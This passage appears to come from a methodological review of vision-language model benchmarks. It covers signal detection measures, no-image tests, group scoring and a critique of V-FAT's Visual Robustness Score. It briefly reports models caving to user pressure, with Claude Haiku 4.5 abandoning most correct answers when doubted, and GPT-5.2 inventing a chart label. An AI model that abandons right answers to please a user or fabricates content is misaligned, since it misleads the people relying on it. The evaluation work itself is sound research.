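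It is debatable whether the human answers are the right target when two sources are replaced. If the video shows a dog, the recording is of a bell and the text describes thunder, it is not obvious that "dog" is the right answer. The annotators looked for the option that the most sources supported. This was usually the one that matched the intact source, apparently because the replaced material seldom matched another option. Their answers therefore depended partly on the list of options. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options, the accuracy of two Qwen models on these items fell by more than 60 percentage points, from 64–69%. A model that abstained with two replaced sources might simply not be using the list as a clue, so abstaining too often in this case is weaker evidence of a fault than failing to abstain with three.

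Evidence can also be missing without any conflict. To test this, Oamen and colleagues built SciFigBench (a separate benchmark of method diagrams, *SciFigBench* (2026), has the same name). They blurred a single label in a chart and asked what it was. Some labels could not be recovered from the rest of the chart, so a model should admit that it cannot read them. In one chart the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart. Other labels could be inferred, for instance from the scale of an axis, and a model should work those out. Including these labels helps detect a model that declares every blurred label unreadable, much as including true text helps detect a model that rejects every statement.

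GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close on the usual measures. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 for its descriptions and 78.4% for accuracy on reasoning questions, while Gemini scored 90.2 and 81.0%. Both kept to the image on 89% of the false claims in captions. But when asked directly about an unrecoverable label, Gemini's answers included a statement that it was unreadable in 71% of cases, compared with only 8% for GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 described the whole chart freely, it mentioned the problem in 23% of cases, so a direct question seems to make it more likely to name a label. The two models were again similar on the inferable labels, with 66% of Gemini's guesses and 59% of GPT-5.2's correct.

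A resistance score would therefore not have revealed the largest difference between these models. The measures overlap more across all eight models. Oamen and colleagues report correlations of 0.83 to 0.95 between description quality and the behavioural measures, although their percentages for direct questions about unrecoverable labels give a rank correlation of only about 0.71. Most models that scored low on description also did poorly at indicating what they could not read, so the extra measure is mainly useful for choosing between the best models.

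### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Gemini 2.0 abstained more than any other model both when all three sources were wrong and when only two were. It may be good at recognising when no source is correct, or it may just abstain readily. Similarly, a model that accepts many true statements may be good at recognising them, or it may just accept statements readily. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two explanations.

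The theory assumes that each statement gives the model some amount of evidence that it is true, and that the model accepts the statement when this amount exceeds a threshold. True statements give more evidence on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. Let H be the share of true statements that the model accepts and F the share of false ones. If the evidence in both groups follows a normal distribution with the same spread, then

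d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies. It is negative for a model that accepts readily and positive for one that is reluctant.

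Two invented models, D and E, illustrate the difference:

| Model | True statements accepted (%) | False statements accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90 | 60 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| E | 50 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

E follows a third as much false text as D, so it would score clearly higher on a test of resistance alone. But E has this advantage because it accepts less text of any kind, and D is slightly better at telling true statements from false ones. If true and false statements are equally common and equally important, both models decide correctly 65% of the time. D does better when most of the text is true, and E does better when most of it is false.

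In a small test, the gap in d′ could be due to chance. With 100 true and 100 false statements per model, its standard error would be about 0.29, which is larger than the gap. Showing that the gap is real would take around 1,000 of each.

d′ is undefined for a model that rejects every statement, because z(0) is infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks models whether two photographs show the same animal, avoids this by replacing each rate x/n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). If there are equal numbers of true and false statements, a model that always gives the same reply then has a d′ of 0, even if it rejects every false statement.

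This works when the model has to accept or reject each statement explicitly. If researchers infer acceptance from the final answers, a model that ignores the text but interprets images well will get a high d′, because its answers will agree with most true captions and few false ones. That score is fair for questions about what is visible, but testing whether the model can use text requires questions that the image alone does not answer.

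According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), most studies of sycophancy count only how often models abandon right answers, so d′ cannot be calculated from their results. An exception is *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), which gave GPT-5.1 a true and a false hint for each of 500 mathematics problems. With each of four existing self-correction methods, the model accepted all the true hints and 8–11% of the false ones. With the study's own method, it accepted 88% of the true hints and none of the false ones.

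With the correction for extreme rates, d′ is about 4.3 for the new method and between 4.3 and 4.5 for the older ones. These values depend heavily on the correction, but they don't suggest that the new method is better at distinguishing true hints from false ones. It seems mainly to have raised the threshold for accepting hints. That may still be worthwhile, since the model could usually solve a problem on its own after rejecting a true hint, and its overall accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 84–86% with the other methods.

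The same calculation applies to the abstention rates above. If abstaining counts as correct when all three sources are wrong and as a mistake when only two are, d′ is 1.05 for Gemini 2.0 and 1.08 for Gemini 2.5. The 22-point gap in how often they abstained correctly therefore comes almost entirely from their different thresholds for abstaining. VideoLLaMA2 and Phi-4 have d′ values of about 0.6 and 0.4, so they are worse at recognising when all three sources are wrong, and they also have higher thresholds for abstaining.

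Developers can often move a model's threshold, or criterion, by changing the prompt. *Represented but misread* tested this in 14 comparisons where the answers were not already at an extreme. Changes intended to bias the models shifted the criterion in all 14 but d′ in only three. Merely reordering the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the distinction between d′ and the criterion to when a language model should act. Because the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, comparing how readily two models accept text is meaningful only if both received the same instructions.

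## Right answers that do not depend on the image

Researchers who calculate a flip rate or retention assume that when a model answers correctly without misleading text, it used the image. The model may instead have guessed from the wording of the question. Asked "In what position is the highest bird?", someone who hadn't seen the photograph would probably say that the bird is flying. Other guesses are often right because of question writers' habits. *NaturalBench* (2024), a benchmark designed to prevent such guesses, notes that in the first VQA dataset "yes" was the right answer to 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a".

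Correct guesses made without the image raise clean accuracy and distort every robustness figure calculated from it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, 40 by looking at the image and 40 from general knowledge. A false caption then overturns 20 of the answers that came from the image and none of the others. The flip rate is 20/80 = 25% and retention is 75%, even though the caption overturned half of the answers that came from the image. Guesses that flip easily have the opposite effect and raise the flip rate.

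### Withholding the image

The no-image test gives a model the same questions without the pictures. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) applied it to six popular benchmarks. Some questions, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contained their own answer, and others, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", needed only general knowledge. For 57% of the ScienceQA questions, at least six of eight text-only language models gave the right answer.

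The study proposes two measures for each model and benchmark:

multimodal gain = S(image) − S(no image)

multimodal leakage = max(0, S(no image) − S(base)).

A model's gain is its score with the pictures minus its score without them. Its leakage is the amount by which its score without the pictures exceeds the score of the language model it was built on, before any training with images. The researchers interpret leakage as a sign that test questions got into the multimodal training data. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with the pictures and 43.6% without them, a gain of only 1.2 points. Its base model scored 25.7%, so its leakage was 17.9 points. GeminiPro-Vision scored almost the same with the pictures, 44.4%, but had a gain of 5.0 points and no leakage.

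Both measures can be distorted when a model refuses to answer or replies in an unusable format. When the researchers first showed Sphinx's base model two worked examples, its score rose to 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. Refusals can also inflate the gain. On the study's own benchmark, MMStar, Qwen-VL-Chat and Monkey-Chat scored 37.5% and 38.3% with images, but their gains were 23.9 and 13.5 points. The gains differ mainly because Qwen-VL-Chat scored only 13.6% without images, well below the 24.6% expected from random choice, while Monkey-Chat scored 24.8%. The two gains are almost equal if measured from the level of random choice.

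To build MMStar, the researchers started with 22,401 questions from the six benchmarks, dropped those that more than two of the eight language models could answer, and selected 1,500 of the rest by hand. MMStar is still in use, for example in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026). The filter removes questions that language models can already answer, but it does not detect patterns that a model could learn from the answers. According to *NaturalBench*, "sad" is three times as likely as "happy" to be the right answer to MMStar's questions about emotions. The same study trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of several benchmarks, without any images. On the other half, GPT-3.5 did far better than chance and sometimes as well as a vision-language model trained with the images.

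### The same images with different questions

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, each with its original question, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder variants. The first rewrites the original question. The second combines several smaller questions about details of the image, and the third combines such questions with the original one. For the fourth, Gemini saw only the image, so the wording is not based on any existing question.

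All eleven models did worst on these image-only questions. Most open-weight models fell to 10–16%, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0%, more than any commercial model in the test. Singla and colleagues then withheld the images from the six smaller open-weight models, whose accuracy dropped to between 1% and 9% on every kind of question. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

| Model | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Image-only question, with image | Image-only question, no image |
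|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |

Few of the right answers on this benchmark can have come from the wording alone. This includes answers to the original questions, so guessing is unlikely to explain much of the drop between the original and the image-only questions. Phi-4 lost 40 points, but without the image it had answered only 5% of the original questions correctly, so lost guesses can explain about 5 of those points at most. The image-only questions were harder. Singla and colleagues used Claude to rate difficulty on a five-point scale, and these questions averaged 4.07, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Their answer key was also harder to write, since human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's answers to them and only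 12–22% of its answers to the other variants.

The no-image test excluded commercial models because of the cost of running them, so some of their lead on the image-only questions could come from guessing. Guessing is unlikely to explain much of that lead if the question text alone helps the commercial models as little as it helps the open models.

A low no-image score doesn't prove that a model uses the picture when it has one, because the score counts only correct guesses. Without a picture, a model would answer that a rabbit has two ears. That guess is wrong for CounterCount's four-eared rabbit, so a test made up of such pictures would give a no-image accuracy near zero even for a model that always ignored the picture.

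Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, avoid this problem by measuring influence on the answer whether or not the answer is right. They calculate a Shapley value for each word and image patch, which is its average effect on the probability of the model's answer across many combinations of the other words and patches. If Φ_T is the sum of the absolute values for the text and Φ_I the sum for the image, then

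text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I).

In four models from 2023 and 2024, the text contributed more than the image on every task. That isn't a fault in itself, because the question determines which parts of the image are relevant.

### Credit for the whole group

Group scoring gives credit only when a model answers every question in a matched set correctly. If a set pairs the same question with two pictures that have different right answers, a model that ignores the pictures and gives the same answer twice gets no credit.

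The group score depends on how a model's errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. Take 100 groups of four yes-no questions, and a model that is right 80% of the time on each of the four. It makes 80 errors in total. If they all fall in the same 20 groups, group accuracy is 80%. If each falls in a different group, only 20 groups are free of errors and group accuracy is 20%. Independent errors would give 0.8⁴ = 41%. In general, with k questions per group and accuracy a on each,

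max(0, 1 − k(1 − a)) ≤ group accuracy ≤ a,

and independent errors give aᵏ. Guessing on four yes-no questions earns 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

Benchmarks differ in what they keep fixed within a group. *Winoground* (2022) keeps the words fixed and changes their order. Each of its 400 sets has two images and two captions, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". It was made for models that rate how well a caption fits an image. A model gets credit for a set only if it gives the two correct pairings the two highest of the four ratings, which happens by chance one time in six.

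*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,129 yes-no questions about 346 images, 181 of which the team edited by hand to change the right answers. Question-pair accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of an image, and figure accuracy is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly. Some questions, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, also have a version with no image, for which an admission of uncertainty counts as right. GPT-4V had the highest question-pair accuracy of the 15 models tested, at 31.4%.

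NaturalBench combines the two approaches by asking two questions about each of two similar photographs, with the right answer changing between photographs and between questions. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan et al., 2023) changes only the order of the answer options. In one example, a model had to count apples and could choose 4, 3, 2 or 1. It chose the right number in three of the four orders but not the fourth, so it earned no credit.

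| Score | Fixed within the group | Varied | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground group score | Words of the captions | Word order, image | 16.7% |
| HallusionBench question-pair accuracy | Question | Image | 25% for two images |
| HallusionBench figure accuracy | Image | Question | 25% for two questions |
| NaturalBench group accuracy | Pair of images, pair of questions | Which image goes with which question | 6.25% |
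| MMBench rotation | Image, question, text of the options | Order of the options | 0.4% for four options |

Rotating the options removes credit for lucky guesses and for always choosing the same letter, but not for general knowledge, because the right answer stays the same. One MMBench question asks whether the African elephant is the smallest or the largest land animal, and a model that knows the answer can choose it in any order without the image. On an early version of MMBench, InternLM2-XC2 scored 26% without images. Liu and colleagues later added a check for questions that most models in a text-only panel could answer. Only a group in which the right answer changes with the image rules out credit for such knowledge by design. When the NaturalBench researchers repeated their GPT-3.5 experiment on their own questions, the model scored no higher than chance after training without images.

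NaturalBench also provides enough data to check what group accuracy adds to ordinary accuracy. The last column shows what independent errors would give, in percent:

| | Accuracy | Group accuracy | Accuracy to the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
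| BLIP-2 (3B) | 56.2 | 2.1 | 10.0 |

For the two best models, accuracy alone is enough to predict group accuracy. Group scoring widens the gap between o3 and people from 11 points to 37, almost entirely because it raises both figures to the fourth power. For the weaker models, group accuracy does add information. It is lower than it would be if their errors were independent, because these models tend to repeat an answer across images. A repeated answer is right for one of the two images but fails both groups of questions that depend on the difference between them. BLIP-2 scores above chance on single questions but below chance on groups.

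A model that repeats an answer may still be able to see the difference. *NaturalBench* tested this by adjusting the threshold for each group so that a model had to give each of the two possible answers twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 14.4% to 49.7%. The adjustment makes the task easier, since only six arrangements of the answers remain and chance rises to 16.7%, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. Much of the low group accuracy reflects a readiness to say "yes", which signal detection theory treats as a matter of criterion, not sensitivity.

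### Large groups and ambiguous questions

A group score counts a group as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The score therefore falls as groups grow, even if the model and the difficulty of the questions stay the same. If errors are independent, a model that answers 90% of single questions correctly would score 81% on groups of two, 66% on groups of four and 43% on groups of eight. A group score of 50% means little without the group size, and comparing scores across benchmarks with different group sizes is misleading. Reporting single-question accuracy alongside the group score solves most of this problem, because readers can then compare the group score with aᵏ, the score expected if errors are independent, where a is the single-question accuracy and k is the group size.

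Strict scoring can also hide differences between weak models. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) gave three models the easier task of finding the image for a caption among all 800 Winoground images. CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten for 81% of the captions and LXMERT for only 27%, although their Winoground scores were similarly poor.

Flawed questions lower scores more when questions are graded in groups and every answer in a group must be right. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and the flaws are scattered at random, a perfect model can score 95% on single questions but only about 81% on groups of four. Diwan and colleagues found many flawed questions in Winoground. In some sets, one caption fits both images, so even a perfect respondent who rates each pairing separately could score zero. In 38 sets, a necessary detail is small, blurred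 or otherwise hard to see, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. By the researchers' count, only 171 of the 400 sets cleanly test whether a model understands how words combine.

The flaws don't explain the low scores, though. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) tested a newer model, SigLIP 2-Giant, and removing the flawed sets raised its group score by only about two points, from 13.3% on all 400 sets to 15.2% on the 171 clean ones. Both scores are below the 16.7% expected by chance.

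### Checking knowledge and perception first

A group score shows that a model failed somewhere in the set without showing why. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, arrange the questions in stages so that an error at the end has fewer possible causes. Their target is the language prior, by which they mean a model's tendency to answer from patterns in text while disregarding the image. The benchmark, whose images V-FAT reuses, has 302 scenarios that contradict common knowledge, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. Each scenario has four tests:

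1. Knowledge: with a normal picture, does the model know that the statue holds a torch and not a sword?
2. Perception: with the altered picture, does it recognise that the statue is there and an umbrella is not?
3. Willingness to contradict common sense: with the altered picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword, does it accept this?
4. Language prior: with the altered picture alone, does it say that the statue holds a sword?

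Each test consists of a true and a false statement, and the model has to judge both correctly, so tossing a coin passes a test 25% of the time. The staged score is

staged score = items that pass all four tests / items that pass the first three.

LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B passed the final test on almost the same share of all items, 20.9% and 21.0%, which is no better than chance. On the items where each model had the knowledge and perception it needed, LLaVA followed the altered picture 42.0% of the time and InstructBLIP 14.6% (their staged scores). InstructBLIP did better on the items where it had failed an earlier test, which suggests that many of its passes there were luck.

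Staged scores and plain accuracy on the final test have a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the eleven models with both scores, although Lee and colleagues conclude that the two clearly lack correlation. For GPT-4o the two scores are nearly equal (89.8% and 89.4%) because it passed nearly all the earlier tests. The staging matters more for a few comparisons, such as Gemini Pro Vision with GPT-4V. Gemini was ten points behind in plain accuracy (65.5% against 75.6%) but slightly ahead in the staged score (79.0% against 77.6%), so its extra errors came mostly from items where it had already failed a basic test.

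Staged scores for weak models are based on few items. LLaVA-1.5-13B passed both the knowledge test and the test of willingness on only about 74 of the 302 scenarios, and InstructBLIP-7B on only about 50, before the perception test removed more. As with flip rates, each model is also judged on a different set of items. A model may also fail an early test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed the knowledge and perception tests on every item, probably because of the single prompt that Lee and colleagues used, since the 13B version passed the perception test 92% of the time.

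The perception test is also incomplete, because it checks whether the model recognises the statue but not whether it can see the sword. A model could pass it and still fail the last test because the sword was unclear. Fang and colleagues ask about the decisive detail directly. For their photograph of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, they ask whether soccer is being played, whether the women are playing it, and whether the women are playing volleyball. When Gemma 3 4B had completed a sentence with the wrong word suggested by the text, it still passed the first check in 93% of cases and the second in 88%, but it rejected the false alternative in only 16%. When it had used the image to correct its text-only answer, it rejected the false alternative in 60% of cases.

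A model that always answered "yes" would pass the first two checks and fail the third, much as Gemma did, because the right answer is "yes" to every question in the first two checks and "no" to every question about a false alternative. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that Gemma recognized the soccer in the image and then followed the text anyway. VLind-Bench pairs true and false statements, so it would have detected a model that always agrees at the first stage.

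## The Visual Robustness Score: accuracy combined with trap avoidance

The Visual Robustness Score requires only one answer per question, whereas VLind-Bench's staged score requires four tests per scenario. It combines the share of answers that are right with the share that avoid the trap. Wang and colleagues introduced it in January 2026 with V-FAT, a benchmark of images that contradict common sense. The score takes the type of error into account, but its formula achieves less than they claim, and it ranks models almost exactly as accuracy does in the results that allow a comparison.

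### Three levels of conflict

V-FAT starts from about 800 images in two earlier collections, VLind-Bench and WEIRD. To make the VLind-Bench images, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 550 scenarios, had DALL-E 3 draw the plausible ones, and kept the 302 scenarios that passed two rounds of review by graduate students. For V-FAT, multimodal models turned each image and its question into six test items, one for each combination of three levels and two answer formats. V-FAT has 4,026 items, which a separate model checked.

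The levels differ in whether the image is unusual and whether the prompt is false. For the scenario in which the Statue of Liberty holds a sword, they would look like this:

| Level | Image | Prompt | Right answer | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statue with a sword | Neutral question | Sword | Torch |
| 2 | Statue with a torch | Claims that it holds a sword | Torch | Sword |
| 3 | Statue with a sword | Claims that it holds a torch | Sword | Torch |

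At level 1 only the model's own expectations can mislead it, and at level 2 only the prompt can. At level 3 both push it toward the same wrong answer. In the multiple-choice format, the model chooses between what the image shows and the trap. In the open-ended format, it writes a short phrase, which a DeepSeek model marks as right or wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested twelve models, all released in 2025. These are the accuracies of six of them and the average of all twelve, in percent:

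| Model | Choice, level 1 | Choice, level 2 | Choice, level 3 | Open, level 1 | Open, level 2 | Open, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.1 | 78.8 | 95.4 | 80.5 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 58.6 |
| Seed 1.6 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 | 44.4 |
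| Gemma-3-12B | 54.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of twelve | 74.4 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 58.3 |

Level 3, which pairs the unusual image with a false prompt, affected Gemini-3-Flash and Seed 1.6 very differently. Gemini's multiple-choice accuracy was 95.4%, slightly higher than with a neutral question. Seed's fell by 11.6 points to 50.7%, about what guessing between two options would give. Most models were closer to Gemini than to Seed. On average, the false prompt lowered accuracy on unusual images by 4 points in the multiple-choice format and 9 points in the open-ended one. These drops are too small to match the "visual collapse" that the benchmark's summary describes.

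The answer format changed some results more than the false prompt did. At level 2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.2% to Gemma-3-12B's 46.4% in the multiple-choice format, but 40.4% to Gemma's 60.9% in the open-ended one. In the open-ended task at this level, the model has to explain the scene under the false premise, so trying to do what the user asks may lead it further from the image than choosing an option would.

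The results seem to come from less than half of the benchmark. The 4,026 items would give 671 questions per level and format, but all but one of the accuracies reported for a single level and format match a whole number of correct answers out of 302, which is the number of scenarios in VLind-Bench. The exception, 67.72% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B, is probably a misprint for 67.22%, which is 203 out of 302 and agrees with the average printed beside it. With 302 questions, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so many of the differences between models are uncertain.

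### The formula and its limits

Let a be the share of answers that are right and t the share that match the trap. Resistance is R = 1 − t, and the Visual Robustness Score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance:

S = 2aR / (a + R).

The two components are not independent. Every answer is right, matches the trap, or is some other error, so if e is the share of other errors (including refusals), then R = a + e. Resistance can never be lower than accuracy. Substituting a + e for R gives

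S = a + ae / (2a + e).

The score S equals accuracy a plus a bonus for errors that don't match the trap. The bonus is zero when every error matches the trap, giving S = a, and largest when none does, giving S = 2a / (1 + a). A model that is right half the time can therefore score between 0.50 and 0.67. The bonus never exceeds about 0.17, and at 90% accuracy it is at most 0.05.

A multiple-choice question with only two options leaves no room for other errors as long as the model gives a valid reply. The score then equals accuracy exactly. V-FAT's multiple-choice format comes close to this. In a breakdown of errors, Wang and colleagues found that 59.0% of multiple-choice answers followed the image and 31.9% the trap, which leaves 9.1% for other errors. The open-ended shares were 49.5%, 17.1% and 33.3%. (Both accuracies are well below the averages of 72.6% and 61.0% in the main results, so the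 breakdown must cover other items or models.)

Applying the formula to these shares gives 0.63 for multiple choice and 0.62 for open-ended answers. Accuracy differs by more than nine points between the formats, but the scores differ by only one point. The open-ended format leaves more ways to be wrong without matching the trap, and the bonus for those errors almost offsets the lower accuracy. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that models follow the image about equally well in both formats.

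### Why a harmonic mean

The harmonic mean of two unequal numbers is closer to the smaller one than the arithmetic mean is. Wang and colleagues chose it because, in their view, it penalises two kinds of model that an arithmetic mean would not. One gets its accuracy by guessing the answer the text suggests. The other is highly accurate in neutral settings but always follows misleading instructions.

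The formula does not penalise a model for guessing. Suppose a model ignores the image and the prompt and always gives the usual answer. At level 2 the usual answer is right, so the model has an accuracy of 100%, a resistance of 100% and a perfect score of 1. At levels 1 and 3 it scores zero, but its accuracy there is also zero, so the formula adds no further penalty. A right answer counts the same whether it came from the image or from a guess.

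The formula does not specifically penalise the other kind of model either, because each level has its own score. High accuracy at level 1 does not enter the score for level 3. Within one level, a model cannot combine high accuracy with low resistance, since every right answer also avoids the trap. Accuracy is therefore always the smaller number, which counts for more in a harmonic mean.

The argument makes more sense when resistance is measured in a separate test. In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) took the harmonic mean of seven scores for each of 42 small or low-cost models. One score was accuracy, and another was the share of initially correct answers that a model kept through three rounds of user pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 66.8% but kept only 7.8% of its correct answers. Its seven scores have an arithmetic mean of 0.55 and a harmonic mean of 0.31, so the harmonic mean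 reflects this weakness more clearly.

The harmonic mean also makes the result depend heavily on how researchers measure the weakest component. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 68.6% of its right answers in the first two rounds, when the user only asked it to reconsider or expressed doubt, before the false answer appeared in the third. If only switches to the false answer count as failures, the model's resistance rises from 7.8% to 77.6%. This figure is generous because the test stopped at the first change, so on many questions the model never saw the false answer. Using this figure would double the harmonic mean to 0.61 but raise the arithmetic mean only to 0.65. The choice of mean matters less for most of the 42 models. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.97, though some models move by up to ten places.

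Search engine evaluation gives a better reason for using the harmonic mean. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the system retrieves. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets* points out that a system can reach 100% recall by returning every document. The arithmetic mean of its precision and recall would then be at least 50%, even though the search is useless. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, the harmonic mean is 0.02%.

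*PhD* (2024), a benchmark for visual hallucination, applies the same reasoning to yes-no questions. It takes the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and on those whose answer is "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. The corresponding case in V-FAT is a model that refuses every question. It never matches the trap, so it has 100% resistance but zero accuracy, which gives an arithmetic mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of zero. Some protection against such models is justified, but none of the twelve models in V-FAT is close to that extreme. For ordinary models, the main effect of the harmonic mean is that resistance counts for less than it would under the arithmetic mean.

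### How much an avoided trap is worth

The arithmetic mean of accuracy and resistance is a + e/2, so a right answer earns one point, a trap answer earns none and any other error earns half a point. The mean is easy to interpret because accuracy and resistance are both shares of the same answers. Precision and recall, by contrast, have different denominators, and *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) notes that an average of the two has no interpretation as a probability.

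The harmonic mean has no fixed credit for an other error. Hand and Christen (2018), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, showed that the harmonic mean of precision and recall equals a weighted arithmetic mean whose weights depend on the system being evaluated. Accuracy and resistance behave in the same way:

S = [R / (a + R)] × a + [a / (a + R)] × R.

Accuracy has a weight of 55% for the invented model A and 64% for B, which chose the trap less often. Hand and Christen consider this variation in weights a fundamental flaw in the measure they studied, because the relative importance of two goals should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system being evaluated.

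The table adds two more invented models, F and G, to the three that had the same clean and misled accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Trap answers | Resistance | Arithmetic mean | Visual Robustness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.700 | 0.643 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.540 | 0.537 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
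| G | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The score clearly separates B from A, which misled accuracy could not do. It barely separates A from C, although the misleading text cost C many more correct answers, because the score is calculated only from the answers given with that text and so cannot measure how many answers changed.

The comparison between F and G is more troubling. G answers ten more questions per hundred correctly, but F has the higher score because 45 of its 50 errors do not match the trap. Whether F should rank higher depends on how much credit those 45 errors deserve. If a correct answer earns one point, a trap answer earns nothing, and any other wrong answer earns v points, F averages 0.5 + 0.45v points per question and G averages 0.6. F is better only if v is above about 0.22.

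For a system that checks web pages for phishing, v could easily be that high. Accepting the brand an attacker planted lets the page through, whereas naming a third brand, or none, may still raise an alarm. But if a blind person asks what is in a photograph, being told that the bird is nesting is no better than being told that it is sitting, so G would be the better model.

The harmonic mean has its own implicit value of v, which varies with the model. Consider the effect of turning a few of a model's trap answers into other errors, compared with turning the same number into right answers. The first change raises the score by a fraction

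v = a² / (a² + R²)

of what the second would. This is 0.41 for A and 0.24 for B. For a model with 90% accuracy and 95% resistance it is 0.47. No user would have chosen these values on purpose, and Hand and colleagues argue that the overriding concern in choosing a measure should be to match it to the objective.

Other errors are also the category that V-FAT explains least. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these general failures often exceed 40% in open models, and that the benchmark can't show whether they come from the image encoder, the language model or the connection between the two. At a given accuracy, a model with more of these failures gets a higher Visual Robustness Score.

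### Whether the score changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues report overall scores for five models in a comparison of model size and reasoning. The accuracies here are the averages of the two formats:

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Visual Robustness Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.0 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.7 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 66.0 | 0.72 |
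| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.7 | 0.71 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from a tie in the rounded scores. The score is five or six points higher than accuracy for every model, so the bonus for other errors barely affects the comparison.

The table also contradicts one of the study's main conclusions, that increasing model size steadily improves accuracy but only marginally improves the score. Between the 7-billion and the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy rose by 7.8 points and the score by 0.08, which is 8 points on the same scale. The relative increases are also nearly equal, at 12% for accuracy and 11% for the score.

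The scores for single levels also follow accuracy. At level 3, Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.895 and Seed 1.6 scored 0.514, with average accuracies of 86.4% and 47.5%. Solving the formula for resistance suggests that Gemini chose the trap in roughly 7% of its answers and Seed in roughly 44%, while other errors made up 6–9% for each. Trap answers therefore account for almost the whole gap between the two models, but readers have to undo the averaging to see this. Reporting the share of trap answers would have been simpler.

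An independent benchmark gives the score a better chance to differ from accuracy. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, made 300 pairs of images, each with one unusual image and one ordinary counterpart, such as a hand with six fingers and a hand with five. Their multiple-choice questions have four options, namely the right answer for each of the two images and two further wrong answers. A model that errs can therefore avoid the trap. They report how many of the errors on unusual images match the usual answer, which is enough to calculate the Visual Robustness Score:

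| Model | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, unusual images (%) | Trap answers, unusual images (%) | Score, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 81.7 | 10.7 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6 | 74.4 | 20.9 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.3 | 71.7 | 20.3 | 0.755 |
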